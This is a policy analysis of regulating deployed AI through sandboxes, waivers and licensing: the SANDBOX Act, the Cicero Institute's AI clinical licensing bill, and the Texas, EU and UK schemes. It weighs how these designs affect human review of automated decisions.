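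Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often cited on the value of slow adoption. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, partly because regulation demands caution there, and that this gives society time to adapt. This is mostly a description of how technology spreads, not a case for leaving rules vague. They also want governments to help useful AI spread, and one of their examples is the US law that gave electronic signatures legal force, a clear rule that sped up adoption.

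The best-known recent calls for delay concern the development of AI rather than its use. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic urged the industry to slow the development of AI systems, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Both companies announced what they were doing. A pause in training also wouldn't stop a hospital from replacing its reviewers with a model that already exists.

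Critics of regulatory silence make three complaints, one of which is that nobody is held accountable for it. A court can strike down a rule, but it's much harder to challenge an agency for not writing one. British MPs who objected to their regulators' waiting could do little more than criticize it.

Another complaint, only partly right, is that silence favors large firms because they can afford lawyers and survive a penalty. A $5 million penalty would hurt a small lender far more than a big bank. But a start-up with few assets can't lose much more than it has, so it may take risks that a bank wouldn't. Doctronic, a small company, launched without hearing from the FDA.

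The third is that delay withholds benefits. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, points to closing rural hospitals and long waits for care, and writes in *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026) that "Delaying solutions is a choice to maintain these harms." This is a fair point if the software works, but delaying software that doesn't work prevents harm.

So a lot depends on whether anyone learns anything during the delay. Take the cost model's $4 reviewer again, but count everyone's losses, including customers'. If extra errors cost $2 per decision, removing the reviewer gains society $2. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the software is much worse than it looks and that extra errors would cost $20, so removing the reviewer loses $16. With a million decisions a year, the expected results over two years are:

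| What happens in the first year | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms remove reviewers everywhere | −$1.6 million | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Firms keep reviewers and test nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firms remove reviewers from 1% of decisions and count the errors | −$16,000 | $1.6 million | $1.58 million |

Once firms know the error rate, they bring reviewers back if the software is bad and do without them if it is good. If nobody has run a test, firms face the same choice in the second year as in the first, and keeping the reviewers is still the better option. A test of 10,000 decisions would find about 20 extra errors if the software is good or 200 if it is bad, a difference that is easy to detect.

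These figures are invented, and they favor the first option by assuming that firms can rehire reviewers at no cost. The ranking also depends on the 20% chance of bad software. If that chance is below about 11%, removing reviewers everywhere beats the test. Pure delay is the best option only if the test is dangerous or if someone else is finding out whether the software is bad.

### The SANDBOX Act

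Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal rules for an AI product. The company would name each rule, explain why it needed relief, list the foreseeable risks and describe how it would reduce them.

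OSTP would have 14 days to pass the request to the agency in charge of the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, or 120 with an extension. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume the agency had no objection. Under the CFTC's policy, by contrast, a failure to respond is never approval. OSTP would then have 45 days to give the company a written agreement. A company could therefore have its terms about five months after applying.

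Waivers would last two years, with up to four renewals of two years each. OSTP would have to renew unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the problem. Companies would report harmful incidents within 72 hours. The program would end after 12 years.

*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) explains that if an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP, which would have the final say. OSTP could also propose waivers itself and, if an agency refused, decide its own appeal. Each year it would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which both houses could approve by simple majority without a filibuster.

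The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The bill's definitions partly support that worry. An AI product is anything that contains an AI system "in whole or in part", and the rule that a company wants waived doesn't have to be about AI. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, adds that many details of the process favor applicants. For example, an agency must explain why it couldn't approve part of a request if it refuses, but not if it does nothing. An understaffed agency might let difficult applications through just to avoid having to explain a refusal.

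Under the SANDBOX Act, if an agency does not act on a waiver application within 90 days, OSTP "may proceed" with it but doesn't have to, and no waiver takes effect until the company has an agreement with both OSTP and the head of the agency. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that waivers would be automatic after 90 days. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency head won't sign.

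The bill's definition of economic damage is a less obvious weakness. The bill directs agencies to weigh the "risk of economic damage", but defines that as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. If an AI agent put a retiree's savings into a bad investment, the loss might not count unless the agency could call the agent's conduct an unfair or deceptive practice.

In defense of Cruz's bill, the Senate Commerce Committee stresses its safeguards against health, safety and fraud risks in *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, and argues that regular reports on waivers would help Congress make better rules. Consumers would also keep any existing right to sue for damages. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told a Senate hearing that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX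 Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

The clarity would be patchy. A company with a waiver would know its legal position for two years, but its competitors would know no more than before. The exception is a waiver that OSTP proposed itself, which other companies could apply to use. A company also has to name the rule it wants waived, which is difficult if it doesn't know whether any rule applies. OSTP could help it identify the likely rules, but that help wouldn't bind the agency.

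The bill would also do less to remove human reviewers than either side implies. It doesn't mention human review, and Kraus points out that it can't waive federal statutes or state laws. It couldn't let software prescribe drugs, because states decide who may prescribe. Kraus also cites a request from the US Chamber of Commerce to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refuse credit. Congress put that duty in a statute as well, so lenders would probably still have to give reasons if the regulation were waived.

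Transport is a better candidate because many federal regulations there assume a human operator. The law firm Steptoe expects the bill to be especially valuable in highly regulated industries, which is consistent with the cost model.

The Senate referred the SANDBOX Act to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) lists no action since. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. According to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for heavier AI regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. If neither side can pass a bill, companies will still face the federal silence that both sides complain about.

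### A license for the software

The Cicero Institute wants states to license AI as a type of health care provider. Its model bill, published in January 2026 and later renamed the AI Clinical Services Act, would let software with the top level of license diagnose and treat patients and prescribe most drugs without a person supervising each case. The software could not prescribe controlled substances. The bill would change the general rule for any company that qualified, whereas Utah made an exception for a few companies.

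Each company would start with a provisional license of up to two years. A new state board could choose to require, much as Utah does, that physicians confirm a set number of cases before it relaxed their role. To get a full license, the software would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same specialty. The company would carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's and appoint a physician as medical director.

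Regulators' silence would favor the applicant here too. If the board missed its 90-day deadline, a company that swore it met the basic requirements would automatically receive a provisional license, which would last for 90 days or until the board made a decision. If the board had a backlog, software could therefore reach patients before anyone had finished examining it.

The voting rules also favor licensing AI over restricting it. The board would have 11 members, only one of whom would have to be a physician. It could grant a license with as few as four votes, a majority of a six-member quorum. But it would need eight votes to adopt a rule that materially restricted what licensed AI could do. The bill sets aside four seats for experts in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety, and those four members could block any such rule by themselves.

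Nurses and doctors have objected strongly. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union whose members include nurses, a Maryland physician said there would be no accountability when autonomous AI made a mistake. But the bill makes the company civilly liable to patients and lets the board fine it or revoke its license.

During the provisional period, though, the bill would cap damages for harm such as pain and suffering, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. A retired patient with a painful injury loses little income, so the cap could apply to most of the claim. Like the cap in Doctronic's terms of service, this one would also weaken the company's reason to keep a doctor, at the time when the software had the least evidence behind it.

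The union's article also warns that if AI takes over routine visits, fewer doctors may go into primary care, and those who remain may fall out of practice at making their own judgments. These changes would be hard to reverse and too slow for a two-year trial to detect.

Iowa House lawmakers advanced a version of the bill in March 2026 over the opposition of a group of independent physicians, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Cicero's lobbyists have also spoken in favor of the idea in Idaho, and Montana's nurses expect it in their state.

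A state can license AI without removing the doctor. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) take licensing seriously but say that independent practice "may still be a stretch". (Stern also ran the study of FDA approval times.) In a later article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Bressman argued that licensing suits generative AI because it combines an entry test with continued monitoring, as it does for human clinicians. A state could adopt the licensing part of Cicero's plan and still require prior review for risky treatments.

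### Texas, Arizona and Wyoming

Cruz's committee cites Arizona and Wyoming as the American pioneers of sandboxes. Their record is a weak argument for sandboxes, since neither state's fintech sandbox had any participants in mid-2021. The committee's other example, Utah, opened a sandbox for all industries that year.

Texas has gone further on AI. Its House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without a state license or authorization they would otherwise need. The state won't punish them for breaking the rules it has waived, and they report to it every quarter.

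The same legislature kept doctors involved in ordinary practice. According to the American Medical Association, another 2025 Texas law lets health practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell patients and act within the limits of their license. Texas therefore restricts AI in medicine by default and lets companies apply for exceptions from state rules. If some medical companies join the sandbox, researchers could compare them with companies outside it to see whether permission leads companies to remove clinicians.

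### Tests without a broad waiver

The European Union's AI Act requires every member country to have a sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't pay fines for breaching the act during the test. It remains liable for any harm it causes to other people. The company gets less relief than it would under the SANDBOX Act, and the authority stays involved throughout.

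Countries originally had until August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, and added an EU-level sandbox that gives some smaller companies priority, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). The amendment also postponed most of the act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

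Those requirements include human oversight, though not approval of every decision. A promise not to fine a company for breaking them does little before they apply, so at first the sandboxes will offer most companies advice rather than relief from fines. That timing isn't bad, because a lender could use the months before December 2027 to find out how much oversight the authority expected and then decide whether to hire reviewers.

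Britain's medicines regulator has run a scheme called the AI Airlock since 2024. Developers of AI medical devices work with the regulator and the health service to find out what evidence a product needs. Taking part waives no rules and doesn't count as approval. Like Utah's joint interpretation agreements, the Airlock could therefore test the claim about silence. If a developer dropped a plan to keep a clinician in the process after the regulator explained its position, clarity alone would be the likely cause.

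Israel has opened a health sandbox too. *Healthcare AI sandbox points to the next regulatory test* (Sandle, 2026) treats it as an important test case for autonomous medicine and argues that AI will earn public trust only through transparent evidence, strong oversight and clear accountability. A good first piece of evidence would be the number of decisions each product made without a clinician.

Regulators can learn from sandboxes only about the products and people they admit. Ganesh, Guridi and Moraes used official documents to compare 16 AI-relevant sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), all 16 aimed to help regulators learn, and 13 considered benefit to society when choosing participants. Yet businesses were the largest group in every program that published data on who was admitted, even where other organizations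 could apply. No program was explicitly open to individuals or informal groups.

This matters for oversight because a company that sells software and a clinic that uses it may want different things from a reviewer. A vendor's test might show that doctors rarely overrule the software, while a clinic's might show that they had 40 seconds to review each case.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Rule waived | Human review required | Data | End date | Liability |
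|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal agency rules that the applicant names | None, unless the agreement adds it | Reports to OSTP; annual report to Congress | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Consumers can still sue |
| Cicero's model bill | The need for a human clinician | Board may require it for a set number of cases | Annual performance reports to the board | Provisional for up to 2 years, then a full license | Company liable, with some damages capped at first |
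| Texas | State licenses and rules covered by the approval | None set for all tests | Quarterly reports to the state | 36 months, can be extended | No state penalties under waived rules |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | None, but no AI Act fines for good-faith participants | Depends on the plan and the system | Reports on lessons; a company's own report is public only if it agrees | Set in the plan | Company liable for harm |
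| UK AI Airlock | None | Depends on the product | Regulator reports its findings | Set for each group of products | Unchanged |

None of these designs requires a person to approve every decision. Officials and companies would decide case by case how much review each product gets, so two similar products could get quite different amounts.

The data column is more disappointing because the SANDBOX Act would require a company to report how many consumers used its product and what went wrong, but not how many decisions took effect without a person involved. Utah's monthly counts come closer to measuring this. An agency could add such a count to its written agreement at almost no cost, since the software already has to record each decision. Without one, Congress could receive ten years of reports and still not know whether the waivers had removed people from decisions.

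### Will jurisdictions undercut one another?

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) openly presents the institute's bill as a way to win business. It calls the bill an "Anti-California" strategy and predicts that companies will move to states with clear rules on liability and billing. Other states are moving in the opposite direction. A law Nebraska passed in 2025 requires a physician or another qualified professional to make the final review before an insurer denies certain claims, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

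Medicine is partly protected from a race to the bottom, the common fear that states will keep dropping safeguards to attract companies from each other. A provider generally needs permission from the state where the patient is, so a company that moved its headquarters to Iowa would gain access to about three million Iowans but none of California's 39 million residents. Small markets have already limited the appeal of state sandboxes, as Arizona found.

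Cicero's bill would weaken that brake. A state that adopted it would have to license any company in good standing that already held a full license for a similar service in another state. The exceptions are if the company wanted more autonomy than it had there, or if the board found the other state's rules materially less protective. Suppose ten states passed the bill and one of them set easy benchmarks. Companies would apply there first and then present that license to the other nine. A board that thought the benchmarks were too easy would have to show that the first state's rules were materially less protective, which is harder than applying its own.

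Competition can also spread good ideas. If Utah published error rates for each group of medicines and they were low, Idaho could allow the same renewals without repeating the whole trial. The SANDBOX Act would have OSTP share information with state programs and accept joint applications. On September 9, the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes alongside a European Innovation Act. Divissenko sees the principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. They are non-binding, so a country that wanted to attract companies with a lenient sandbox could ignore them, within the limits of the AI Act.

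A stronger remedy would be a single national standard. In an interview with Penn LDI, the researcher Bergman proposed a federal office that would certify autonomous clinical AI, charge developers fees and bind the states. States would still decide how much supervision the software needed. That division makes sense because software reads a blood test equally well in every state, but the supply of doctors varies, and a rural state with few doctors may reasonably accept less review than a state with many. It would also preserve some variation in the review states require, which researchers need to measure how a rule affects reviewers.
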